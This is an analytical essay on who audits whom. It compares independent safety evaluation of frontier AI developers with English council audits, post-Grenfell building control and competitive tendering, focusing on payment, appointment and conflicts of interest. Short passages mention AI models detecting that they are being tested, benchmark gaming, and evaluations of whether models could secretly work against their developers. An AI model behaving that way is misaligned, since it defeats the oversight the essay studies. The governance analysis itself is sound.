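Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

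The reason is plausible, because a description of which methods speed up AI research would help competitors, and publishing it could leave everyone less time to prepare for more capable models. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that was only embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR's spring pilot with four developers gave readers more assurance, because METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November work went further into how Anthropic trains its models, so there was more to withhold.

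Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was on how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A contract that fixed the scope could have required METR's consent to the change, or at least a published explanation.

In its companion review of the August risk report, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Anthropic's report, the company had updated that threshold since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to change a standard as it learns more, but an auditor should then report the result under both the old and new versions.

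Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed already to have been crossed. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's findings prompted the decision.

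### How quickly findings go out of date

On 9 June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, based partly on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Twelve weeks later it published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. The June finding may still have been true of Mythos 5, but by then most people wanted to know about Mythos 5.1.

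New training can give a model abilities that its predecessor lacked, and can also change when it refuses requests or whether it detects that it is being tested. Giving a model new tools can make an audit finding obsolete even without retraining. Findings about the company usually last longer, because structures such as board committees change less often than models do.

If METR is right about the speed-up, findings also go out of date twice as fast as before. Its review of the August report appeared 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it covered. In that time, AI would have made progress that took about seven and a half months at the old rate. By the same measure, an annual audit of the kind Illinois requires could be almost two years behind just before the next one.

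According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security findings, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers (software that screens for dangerous requests) for known chemical and biological weapons.

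If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, it will last, on average, half the time between audits before an auditor has a chance to find it. That is six months with an annual audit and three or four days with a weekly test. A weekly test might have caught the classifier gap almost a year sooner, but only if it included the kind of request that was getting through.

### Auditing continuously

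An auditor must know what has changed before it can do the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose. The developer could automatically notify it whenever a new model becomes available to staff, a safeguard changes or an AI agent gets a new kind of access. The auditor would check each change against the assumptions behind its current findings and suspend any finding that no longer held.

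A standard set of automatic tests would then run on the new version. People would investigate unusual results, because the tests can show that a model now solves twice as many hacking tasks but not whether the safeguards are still adequate. The auditor would also keep a list of past faults and test for them again, in case a later change undid a repair.

Incidents would trigger separate reviews. After a hacking incident in 2026 involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, METR briefly investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. A contract could guarantee such a review, so the auditor would not have to negotiate access during a crisis.

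Continuous tests would produce a lot of false alarms. If an auditor ran 1,000 checks a day and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, its staff would have to look into about ten false alarms every day, and might soon start to skim them. A higher threshold for an alarm would reduce the work but let more real faults through.

A test that runs every week is also easier to game. Developers could train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, until a good score meant very little. Cotra already finds it hard to tell whether companies have made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. Auditors would need to keep some tasks secret and write new ones as models improved. METR found in June that it could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, even with its hardest tasks.

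The auditor might also become part of the system it is supposed to judge. If its weekly tests are so useful that the developer stops running its own, the auditor will be assessing tests that it designed and ran itself when it reports each year on whether the developer's monitoring works. The developer could avoid this by keeping its own tests and hiring a different firm for the annual report, but it would have to give another set of outsiders access to its secrets.

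## When the purchased service is an inspection: council audit and building control

Residents soon notice a missed bin collection, but if an auditor misses a serious error in a council's accounts, the report looks just like one from an auditor who searched carefully and found nothing.

Results are a poor guide to an auditor's quality, because most accounts are roughly right whoever checks them. Suppose 100 councils publish accounts and five sets contain a serious error. A careful auditor finds four of the five and passes the other 96 sets, so about 99 per cent of its clean reports are right. A careless auditor passes all 100, and 95 per cent of its clean reports are right. A resident who reads one report a year might never notice the difference.

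An organisation that pays for a check on itself may also be content with a superficial one if others accept the result. One remedy is for someone else to choose the checker. English law did this for audits of councils' accounts, but in building control it let builders choose who checked their work.

### Who appoints a council's auditor

Each year an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether a council's accounts are free of serious errors. The auditor also considers whether the council has proper arrangements for getting value for money, and can issue a public report if a problem is serious enough.

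Until March 2015 the Audit Commission appointed these auditors and wrote the code they followed. The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 divided the Commission's work among several organisations, listed in the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021). The head of the National Audit Office, which audits central government, took over the code. The Financial Reporting Council, the regulator of company audits, inspects audits of bodies with at least £500m of income or spending. The ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, inspects the other audits and licenses the auditors.

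The Act allowed councils to choose their own auditors, but few wanted to. In July 2016 the government authorised a company, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), to appoint auditors for any council that joined its scheme and to set the fees those councils would pay. By the second round of contracts, which covers the accounts for 2023-24 to 2027-28, 470 of the 475 eligible councils, police bodies and fire authorities had joined, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023).

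### Low fees and few firms

PSAA awarded its first contracts in 2017 and gave price and quality equal weight. Five firms won work, and the largest two, Grant Thornton and Ernst & Young, took 70 per cent of it by value.

Council audits then began to require more work. After the contractor Carillion collapsed in 2018, the Financial Reporting Council expected more evidence from auditors, especially on the value of property and pensions. Some councils had also made their accounts harder to audit by investing in commercial ventures. By 2021 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, thought the fees firms had bid in 2017 no longer bore any relation to the cost of the work.

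For the second round, PSAA cut the weight it gave to price to 20 per cent. It warned councils to expect fees to rise by about 150 per cent in 2023-24, partly to cover requirements that nobody knew about in 2017. A council that had paid £100,000 would pay £250,000.

Higher fees increased competition only slightly. Three firms joined and two left, leaving six. The top two firms' share fell to 59 per cent, although Grant Thornton's 36 per cent was still above the 34 per cent limit PSAA had intended. The first tender secured auditors for 96.5 per cent of the work, and PSAA had to hold a quick second tender to find auditors for most of the rest.

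More money could not quickly increase the number of qualified auditors either. Only a "key audit partner" may sign off a council's audit. The ICAEW's register listed 99 at the time of the 2023 report, one more than in spring 2021, and they spent some of their time on hospitals and other health bodies. The Public Accounts Committee had found that most were over 50.

### Late audits

The share of audits finished on time fell for years. The figures below come from the National Audit Office and, for 2022-23 onwards, PSAA's *February 2026 audit opinion data* (2026).

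| Accounts for | Deadline | Audits on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015-16 | 30 September 2016 | 97% |
| 2016-17 | 30 September 2017 | 95% |
| 2017-18 | 31 July 2018 | 87% |
| 2018-19 | 31 July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019-20 | 30 November 2020 | 45% |
| 2020-21 | 30 September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021-22 | 30 November 2022 | 12% |
| 2022-23 | 30 September 2023 | 1% |
| 2023-24 | 28 February 2025 (legal cut-off) | 90% |
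| 2024-25 | 27 February 2026 (legal cut-off) | 92% |

The government's decision to bring the deadline forward by two months for 2017-18 explains only part of the fall. Auditors had two months to work on the draft accounts for both 2017-18 and 2018-19, yet the share finished on time dropped from 87 to 57 per cent. For 2021-22 they had four months and finished 12 per cent on time. The drop in 2018-19 came in the first year of the cheap contracts, which suggests that price mattered, but the regulator's extra demands arrived at about the same time, and the pandemic slowed work from 2020.

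The National Audit Office asked audit firms and councils' finance officers why audits were late. Both firms and councils were short of qualified staff. Auditors described council work as stressful, poorly rewarded and undervalued, and they left so often that new teams had to repeat work. Some firms also blamed councils' poor record-keeping. The delays were spread across the five main firms, which each completed between 37 and 54 per cent of their 2019-20 audits on time.

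Respondents told the National Audit Office that missing the November 2020 deadline had not had a major effect on the audit firms, which worried more about meeting professional standards. PSAA thought it had no power to write a delivery date for the opinion into a contract. The auditors therefore had, in effect, no deadline, although the councils did. Contractual dates do need care, because an auditor who must sign by a set day may sign before finishing the work.

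The delays also made it harder to spot councils in trouble. The ministry responsible for local government used to treat a late audit opinion as a possible sign of problems at a council, but it could no longer do so once most opinions were late.

### Clearing the backlog with disclaimers

By the end of November 2022, 632 audit opinions were overdue. The backlog later reached almost 1,000, according to the ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026).

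In autumn 2024 the government introduced legal cut-off dates, called backstops. Its guidance, *Local audit reform*, gives 13 December 2024 as the date for all accounts up to 2022-23. Each later year has its own date, the last being 30 November 2028 for 2027-28. An auditor who has not done enough work by the cut-off issues a disclaimer, stating that they cannot give an opinion. The council can then publish its accounts, and the audit counts as delivered.

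The 92 per cent for 2024-25 therefore includes many audits that nobody finished. PSAA (2026) published this breakdown of the 457 bodies in its scheme, excluding pension funds:

| Opinion on the 2024-25 accounts | Bodies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 183 | 40% |
| Disclaimed because of the cut-off | 188 | 41% |
| Qualified because of the cut-off (the auditor accepts the accounts except for certain parts) | 43 | 9% |
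| Qualified or disclaimed for other reasons | 7 | 2% |
| Not yet delivered | 36 | 8% |

Nearly eleven months after the end of the financial year, only 190 bodies (42 per cent) had an audit opinion unaffected by the cut-off. In 2019, auditors had issued opinions for 57 per cent of bodies within four months of the year end.

Extra time after a cut-off did not help much. PSAA's figures imply that auditors issued another 31 opinions on 2023-24 accounts in the year after that cut-off, and 26 were disclaimers.

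A disclaimer also causes trouble in later years. Suppose an auditor disclaims accounts that show reserves of £30m on 31 March 2023. The next year's accounts start from that £30m. The auditor can check every payment the council makes during the year and still not know whether the closing figure is right, because nobody has checked the opening one. Someone has to go back and find evidence for the old balance, and the government is giving councils money for this.

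Ministers had hoped that most of these disclaimers would end with the February 2026 cut-off, but in December 2025 they conceded that this would not happen (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). In *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop*, local government minister McGovern (2026) reported that 9 per cent of the published opinions had improved from disclaimed to qualified and almost 3 per cent had recovered fully.

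The gaps also affected the national accounts. In June 2026 the National Audit Office refused for the third year running to sign off the combined accounts of the UK public sector, which cover councils. Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of English local authorities had submitted audited accounts in time for the combined accounts.

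The cut-offs were probably still sensible. Full audits of accounts from 2019 would have occupied scarce auditors with figures that few people still needed, while newer accounts went unchecked. But judging the system only by whether it met its deadlines would misleadingly suggest that it had almost recovered.

### Redmond's diagnosis

Ministers asked Sir Tony Redmond in 2019 to review council audit, and he reported in September 2020. He doubted that auditors' reports gave full assurance about each council's finances and value for money, though he did not question the auditors' professionalism. He was also concerned about how the contracts balanced price and quality, and thought the fees were too low for auditors to do the job entirely satisfactorily. In *Time for reform*, an article for an accountancy magazine, Redmond (2020) connected the late audits with how audit teams were resourced.

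His main proposal was a single body to buy the audits, manage the contracts, write the code of audit practice and regulate the auditors. In a 2018 review of the Financial Reporting Council, Sir John Kingman had already complained that nobody was looking for problems across the whole system.

In October 2020 the Financial Reporting Council reported that only 40 per cent of the 15 audits it had inspected needed no more than limited improvement. In its 2021 and 2022 inspections the figure was 70 per cent. In January 2022 it imposed its first fine for a poor local audit, of £250,000. The inspection samples were small and weighted towards risky audits, so they are weak evidence about the average audit. But the inspected audits seem to have improved while delays got much worse, and some finance officers found the extra work that regulators required less useful. No organisation was responsible for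 deciding how much delay to accept in return for a more thorough audit.

Inspectors can also approve an audit that does not answer the question residents care about. In the 2020 round, every value-for-money conclusion that the Financial Reporting Council reviewed needed at most limited improvement. Croydon's financial crisis came that autumn. The inspectors were checking whether the work met the code, and their sample may not have included a council in such trouble. Still, audits could get good marks from the inspectors even if Redmond was right to doubt how much assurance the reports gave.

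The government at first rejected the single body. It preferred to have a planned new regulator of company audits take the lead and PSAA continue to do the buying, partly to manage possible conflicts of interest. In January 2023 that regulator was still at least a year away.

### The Local Audit Office in late 2026

A new government returned to a plan close to Redmond's in December 2024, and Parliament legislated for it in April 2026. The Local Audit Office launched at the start of December 2026 (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). It will appoint and oversee the auditors of councils, police and fire bodies and set their standards, taking on these responsibilities in stages until April 2027. Ministers can already ask it to examine authorities whose accounts are inadequate or repeatedly late, and it would publish a summary of its findings.

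Under MHCLG's transition plan, *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025), PSAA's staff and contracts move to the new office in spring 2027. PSAA has extended those contracts to 2030, so most councils will probably keep the same firms for now. Bill Butler, who chairs both PSAA and the new office, told MPs in June 2026 that the system had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency", according to Lepper's *Survey reveals audit still struggling* (2026).

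MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), dated 30 November, promises audit requirements that better match the risks, stronger reporting on value for money and a more sustainable market. The ministry is consulting until February 2027 on later publication deadlines and on what councils must send to the new office.

The new office will combine jobs that ministers once wanted to separate. It will appoint auditors, set their fees and oversee their quality, and it may carry out audits itself or set up a company to do so. The ministry promises a clear division between the office's regulatory and operational work. If the office does audits, *Providers of audit services* (2026), a part of the amended 2014 Act, requires it to arrange for independent people to inspect them and to send their reports to the minister. The office would therefore choose who inspects its own audits.

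### Whether independent appointment was enough

Nearly all councils had an independently appointed auditor both before and after 2015, yet the share of audits finished on time fell from 97 per cent under the Audit Commission to 1 per cent under PSAA's first contracts. Independent appointment therefore did not guarantee that audits would be finished on time. The most likely causes of the delays are low fees, too few auditors, weak council finance teams and the lack of anyone in charge of the whole system.

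Independent appointment had some benefit. Between August 2020 and January 2021, auditors published damaging reports on Nottingham, Croydon and Northampton. An auditor hoping for the council's next contract might have been more cautious. Firms also chose to deliver many opinions late, although signing them unfinished would have been easier. The failures in these years were mostly due to a lack of capacity, and there is much less evidence that auditors were lenient.

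Only nine bodies chose their own auditors, too few to establish whether doing so made opinions more timely. The National Audit Office's figures for 2019-20 imply that six of the nine had their opinions on time, compared with 214 of the 478 in PSAA's scheme. If both groups had the same underlying rate, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of at least six of the nine being on time. The figures also don't show whether the six audits were better organised, better paid or less thorough.

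In *Rebuilding trust*, Murray, a member of staff at CIPFA, argues that local audit is a public good and that pure market mechanisms don't suit it. Events since 2017 support this view of competition on price. But they don't show that public auditors would have done better, because a public body would have had to recruit from the same small group of qualified people.

### When the builder chooses the inspector

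Building control is the check that new and altered buildings meet legal rules on matters such as structure and fire safety. An inspector examines the plans, visits the site at certain stages and issues a certificate when the work is finished. Councils used to do nearly all of this work, but the Building Act 1984 allows builders in England to hire a private inspector instead.

The builder chooses and pays the inspector, but the people who rely on the certificate are mostly those who later live in the building. They usually had no part in the choice and can't check the work behind the walls.

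Suppose a developer pays an inspection firm £50,000 a year in fees, and the firm has doubts about the wall insulation on one block. If the firm refuses to approve it, the developer loses weeks of work and may take every future project to a competitor. If the firm approves it, probably nothing will happen for years, even if the insulation is dangerous. The firm therefore has a financial incentive to approve the insulation despite its doubts. A council department that needs the same fees to pay its staff has a similar incentive.

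The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in its 2024 report that this had affected the National House Building Council (NHBC), the largest private inspector. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the Inquiry as saying that the NHBC had not kept its building control work "essentially regulatory and free of commercial pressures". It had been "unwilling to upset its customers" by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings, contrary to official guidance. The NHBC also insures new homes against defects, but evidently this did not give it enough reason to be strict.

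This was a failure to warn as well as to inspect. An inspector who works on hundreds of sites can see a danger that no single builder or resident could recognise, but the customers who pay the inspector would lose most from a warning. AI safety auditors with several clients could be in the same position.

Beale & Co, a law firm that summarised the report, says the Inquiry found that competition for work had given council departments a similar conflict of interest, which still threatens the system. The Inquiry also criticised LABC, the organisation that represents those departments, for not applying its own processes rigorously, which left it open to manipulation. It found that building control officers lacked the knowledge to assess products properly.

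### The check on Grenfell Tower itself

Kensington and Chelsea council's own building control department, not a private inspector, approved the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, which the council owned and its housing company managed. Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector 'fell below the standards of a competent surveyor'* reports evidence that the surveyor, John Hoban, approved the cladding and insulation without reading their specifications in full.

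A ban on private inspectors would therefore not have prevented this failure. The conflict of interest helps to explain why the NHBC kept quiet about combustible insulation across the industry, but Hoban's mistake of skipping part of a long document looks more like a problem of competence and supervision. The council was also checking work on its own property, and a surveyor might find it awkward to hold up an employer's project.

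The arrangements for council audit and building control differ most in who chose the checker:

| | Council audit under PSAA | Private building control | Council building control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | PSAA, for nearly every council | The builder | The builder, by not hiring a private inspector |
| Who paid | The council, at a fee PSAA set | The builder | The builder, through the council's charges |
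| Who relied on the result | Residents, councillors, lenders and central government | Occupants, buyers and neighbours | Occupants, buyers and neighbours |
| Who checked the checker | The Financial Reporting Council or the ICAEW | An industry register; now the Building Safety Regulator | Mainly the council itself; now also the Building Safety Regulator |

The organisation under inspection paid in all three arrangements, so payment alone cannot explain why the NHBC worried about upsetting its customers while council auditors published reports that embarrassed the councils. Builders could take their fees elsewhere, which councils mostly could not do.

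### Changes since the fire

The Building Safety Act 2022 stopped builders from choosing their own inspector for tall residential blocks. Since October 2023 the Building Safety Regulator has been responsible for building control on blocks in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, which would have included the 24-storey Grenfell Tower. The Act left builders free to choose their inspector for other buildings. Inspectors now have to register with the regulator and show that they are competent, whether they work for a council or a private firm.

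The Inquiry also recommended that an independent panel examine whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control, and whether a national authority should take it over. The government set up the Building Control Independent Panel, which found that the system is still fragmented, with conflicts of interest, uneven capacity and inconsistent oversight.

The regulator for tall blocks soon had its own capacity problem. In 2025 many developers waited months longer than the 12-week target for permission to start building. Developers could no longer replace a slow or strict inspector with another one. That protects residents from a lenient check, but it also left developers and future tenants waiting until the regulator could recruit enough people who understood tall buildings.

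## Payment, competition and the loss of in-house knowledge

A buyer has more control over a supplier if the buyer can hire someone else, if the supplier earns more by doing good work, and if the buyer knows enough to judge that work. Under compulsory competitive tendering (CCT), councils often had few suppliers to choose from, and councils that sold whole departments risked losing the knowledge they needed to judge the work. AI developers also have few auditors to choose from, but they know their own models better than anyone. An auditor that tries hard to please them may be of little use to the public.

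### How many firms wanted council work

Outside firms often did not bid for council contracts. The Centre for Public Services quotes Walsh and Davis's 1993 study for the government, which found that an average of four firms expressed interest in each contract but only 0.96 outside firms bid. No outside firm bid for 35 per cent of the contracts, so the rest attracted about one and a half outside bids each on average (0.96 ÷ 0.65). In school catering and leisure management, councils awarded more than half the work without competition.

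The council's own direct service organisation (DSO) usually bid as well, so a typical council could compare two offers. More bids would probably have lowered the cost. In the Scottish hospitals that Angeles and Milne studied, each extra bid was associated with a 2.5 to 3 per cent fall in cost. If the same was true of councils, getting bids from all four interested firms instead of one would have cut the cost by another 7 to 9 per cent.

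The Audit Commission blamed councils for the lack of competition. The Centre, which opposed CCT, replied that many contractors had other interests or lacked the experience to work for councils. It described a case in Wandsworth where the only bid for school cleaning came from the DSO, whose cleaners had accepted cuts that would have saved nearly £1m a year. The council rejected the bid because contractors were paying lower wages than the DSO had assumed. By changing the contract and tendering again, the council attracted other bidders. It hired four contractors and made nearly 400 cleaners redundant.

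A council can also receive several bids without real competition if the bidders have agreed their prices. Bidding patterns in London led to suspicions that some grounds maintenance firms were colluding on prices, though the Centre offers no proof.

### Bidding low to stay for years

A firm may take a contract at a loss because it expects to recover the money later. Suppose refuse collection costs a firm £1m a year and it bids £950,000 for a five-year contract, losing £50,000 a year. If it has a 55 per cent chance of winning the next five-year contract, it breaks even on average when that contract earns a profit of about £91,000 a year. Ignoring interest, and with contracts of equal length, a low bid pays if

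*q × M > L*

where *L* is the yearly loss on the first contract, *M* the yearly profit on the second and *q* the chance of winning it. The firm can also recover some of its loss sooner, by charging for variations or skipping work that nobody inspects.

Rivals could bid for the second contract, but the firm that held the first already has the lorries and crews and knows what the rounds cost. A rival has to estimate that cost, and is most likely to win when its estimate is too low. Sensible rivals therefore raise their bids to allow for this, or don't bid. If the council has sold its direct service organisation (DSO), there is no in-house bid either.

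The renewals of the early refuse contracts fit this pattern, but so many of the contractors lost money that some may simply have miscalculated.

AI auditors could compete similarly, by accepting poor terms instead of a low price. An evaluator that badly wants inside access to a developer might agree to a narrow scope or weak publication rights. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators choose their work partly for what they can learn from it, for example by trying out a new kind of access.

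An auditor learns about the developer's code, staff and monitoring systems as it works, and replacing it means giving another set of outsiders access to the company's secrets. This would make the auditor harder to drop, which could help the public if the auditor is strict but would protect a lenient auditor just as well.

### Who could audit a frontier developer

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. Since then, developers have signed several large agreements. Anthropic announced one with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

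| Supplier | Size | Work on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 21 to 50 staff in January 2026 | Pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon |
| Apollo Research | 15 to 20 staff in January 2026 | Six people at OpenAI for four months |
| Accenture | Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years | Tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards |
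| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and £66m a year | Government evaluations, some of them published |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Much smaller budget than the UK institute | Government evaluations |

OpenAI's other three assessors are METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI says these agreements fulfil its promise under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a stronger promise in September, that evaluators would have the same access as employees.

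Each of the four has its own subject, so they are not really competing. For example, Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, while METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Apollo's six people are about a third of the staff it had in January. If all six signatories of the accord each wanted four teams of that size, they would need 144 people, a large part of the few hundred available, many of whom work for governments. Money alone may not solve this shortage quickly. METR raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026, but it still has to find people who can do the work. Similarly, higher audit fees for English councils did not produce many more qualified auditors.

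Accounting and security firms could supply more people. They already certify how companies protect data, and some developers use them for this. Desai, whose firm does such work, says these firms know how to assess governance and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. She thinks both are necessary and neither is qualified to assess everything. The US accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company are trying to combine the two approaches by pairing a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

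Buyers also struggle to tell good assessors from bad. The people interviewed in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, most of whom sell AI assurance, say that buyers choose by reputation and that large companies call one of a few well-known names. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A frontier developer has enough experts to judge an assessor for itself, but an insurer or a member of the public reading the assessor's report lacks that expertise.

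More auditors would make it easier to finish the work, but could also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20 per cent chance of approving a doubtful safeguard. A developer that can sound out five auditors before hiring one has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that would approve it. A council that attracts more bids for street sweeping gets a lower price and can still inspect the streets, but the readers of an audit have nothing similar to inspect.

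### How payment affects an honest auditor

In the auditee-pays model, the audited organisation chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for such contracts may end up "rubber stamping". This can happen even if everyone involved is honest.

An auditor might propose six weeks of work on a developer's internal AI agents. The developer offers two weeks because its staff are busy with a launch. The auditor accepts, since two weeks are better than none. The report is accurate, including about its scope, but it covers less than the auditor thought necessary.

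Clients can also influence the standard. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she works with the client "a hundred percent of the time" to define what "good" means, because there are no clear standards. This is sensible, since her clients know their products and customers, but it means they help decide how they will be judged.

Tone can change in a similar way. Suppose the auditor finds five clear faults and five debatable ones. The developer disputes the debatable ones and sends more data, and the auditor drops three. Each decision may be reasonable, but nobody at the developer disputes the debatable findings that favour it, so those all stay in the report.

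Auditing can become more lenient through reappointment even if no auditor changes their standards. Suppose ten honest auditors differ only in how much evidence they require before they call a safeguard adequate. If developers rehire the seven who require the least and drop the other three, the remaining auditors will be more lenient on average than the original ten.

Refusing payment does not remove all of this pressure. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but says in its *Frontier Risk Report* that the need for good working relationships affected its spring pilot with four developers. METR let companies leave the pilot silently, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

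A careful editor would probably cut those claims anyway, but METR might have kept a flattering claim with equally weak support. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing these choices. Its account suggests that a developer can influence an evaluator through access as well as payment, because the developer can end the evaluator's work there by refusing to cooperate again.

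### Which evaluators take developers' money

METR refuses donations even from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts a lot of free use of developers' models. It needs this access for its tests and also uses it for research and engineering. If developers stopped providing it, METR would have to pay for it or do without.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally charges developers a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer cannot work on that developer's evaluation. These are good rules against obvious conflicts, but they cannot remove the hope of another contract. There are so few frontier developers that losing one client could cost an evaluator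 a large share of its income.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

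Goodfire's work for OpenAI is more like consulting. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may be very useful to OpenAI, but a firm that its client might buy is a poor choice for reassuring the public.

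Anthropic's payments to Accenture fit badly with its own test of independence. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic admitted when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

The promised investment is at least $200m a year from each company, which is more than the UK institute's annual budget. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this one more easily than a small non-profit could. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a damning report about a leading model could hurt the rest of its business.

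### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers or business customers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry. They don't yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table also lists donations, government institutes and a third party that assigns the auditor.

| Arrangement | What it cures | What it leaves |
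|---|---|---|
| Industry levy, with an industry body choosing auditors | No single developer can reward or punish its auditor | Developers together may prefer cheap, lenient audits |
| Regulator's fund, with the regulator choosing auditors | Developers lose control of both fees and appointments | The regulator needs enough expertise to choose well, and may face political pressure |
| A third party assigns the auditor and the developer pays a set fee | Developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The fee may be too low, and there may be few auditors to assign |
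| Insurers pay | The payer loses money if the auditor misses an insured risk | Insurers have little reason to care about harm their policies do not cover |
| Business customers pay | The payer wants to know about faults in what it buys | Customers may ignore models that only the developer's staff use, and each can wait for another to pay |
| Donors pay | The evaluator needs no fees from developers | Donors may lose interest, and developers still control access |
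| A government institute does the work | It does not depend on fees | Ministers can cut its budget, and it may publish little |

Brundage and colleagues are most hopeful about insurers and regulators. Two of the many co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company and may have a stake in insurance. The argument is still reasonable, since an insurer wants an accurate estimate of any risk it might have to pay for.

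Insurance works less well for catastrophes. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100bn of damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $1bn, the expected damage is $100m a year but the insurer's expected loss is only $1m. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than $1m a year on an audit that removed the danger completely, although everyone else would gain far more. It would have no reason to pay for an audit if the policy excluded AI, and some insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude such risks.

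A levy could raise enough money fairly easily. If developers had combined sales of $100bn a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100m. But pooling the money would change little if each developer could still choose its own auditor, because the auditor would still need to please that developer.

Who chooses the auditor therefore seems to matter more than who pays, as comparing council audit with building control also suggests. The most promising arrangement for frontier AI is probably to fund audits through a levy, have a body outside the industry assign the auditors, and give those auditors a legal right to see what they need. Without that right, a developer could still obstruct an auditor it had not chosen or paid.

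A developer that keeps paying its auditor can still limit the conflict of interest this creates. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for easier terms. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor, in either direction.

### How councils lost the people who knew the work

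A council that transferred a whole department also transferred most of the people who could specify and check the department's work. The Centre for Public Services called this loss of knowledge one of the most damaging results of compulsory competitive tendering and privatisation, and said councils were increasingly hiring contract managers with no experience of the service. The Centre gave no figures and was campaigning against the policy. But ministers had a similar worry, and let councils keep some professional work out of the tenders so that they would remain an "intelligent client", able to specify and check what contractors did.

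The loss of in-house knowledge may take years to show, because a council usually keeps a few people who used to run the service. If it keeps ten and one in ten leaves each year, three or four remain after ten years (10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5). The replacements for those who left may be good at managing contracts but may never have mended a road or planned a refuse round. The first long contract often ends around this time, and the council has to write a new specification.

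Councils whose DSO won the work kept more of this knowledge, and most CCT contracts went to DSOs. Even in those councils, the client side wrote the specification, while the people who understood the service and its costs worked in the DSO. A supervisor who knew which rounds were badly designed might work in the same building, but the rules discouraged the client side from asking for help with a contract that the DSO would bid for.

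The evidence that councils lost knowledge when they sold departments is mixed. Ealing's client staff spotted their contractor's faults, while a monitoring officer in Portsmouth was unsure of the terms of the council's contract. Neither case includes a measure of how much the staff knew before the transfer, so a loss of knowledge is plausible but hard to distinguish from understaffing.

Councils that bring a service back in-house can recover at least some knowledge if they can get the people back. West Wiltshire, for example, regained most of its computing staff. The TUPE regulations can also help, since staff may move with the work. But managers may stay with the contractor, and they may be the ones who know how to plan and price the service.

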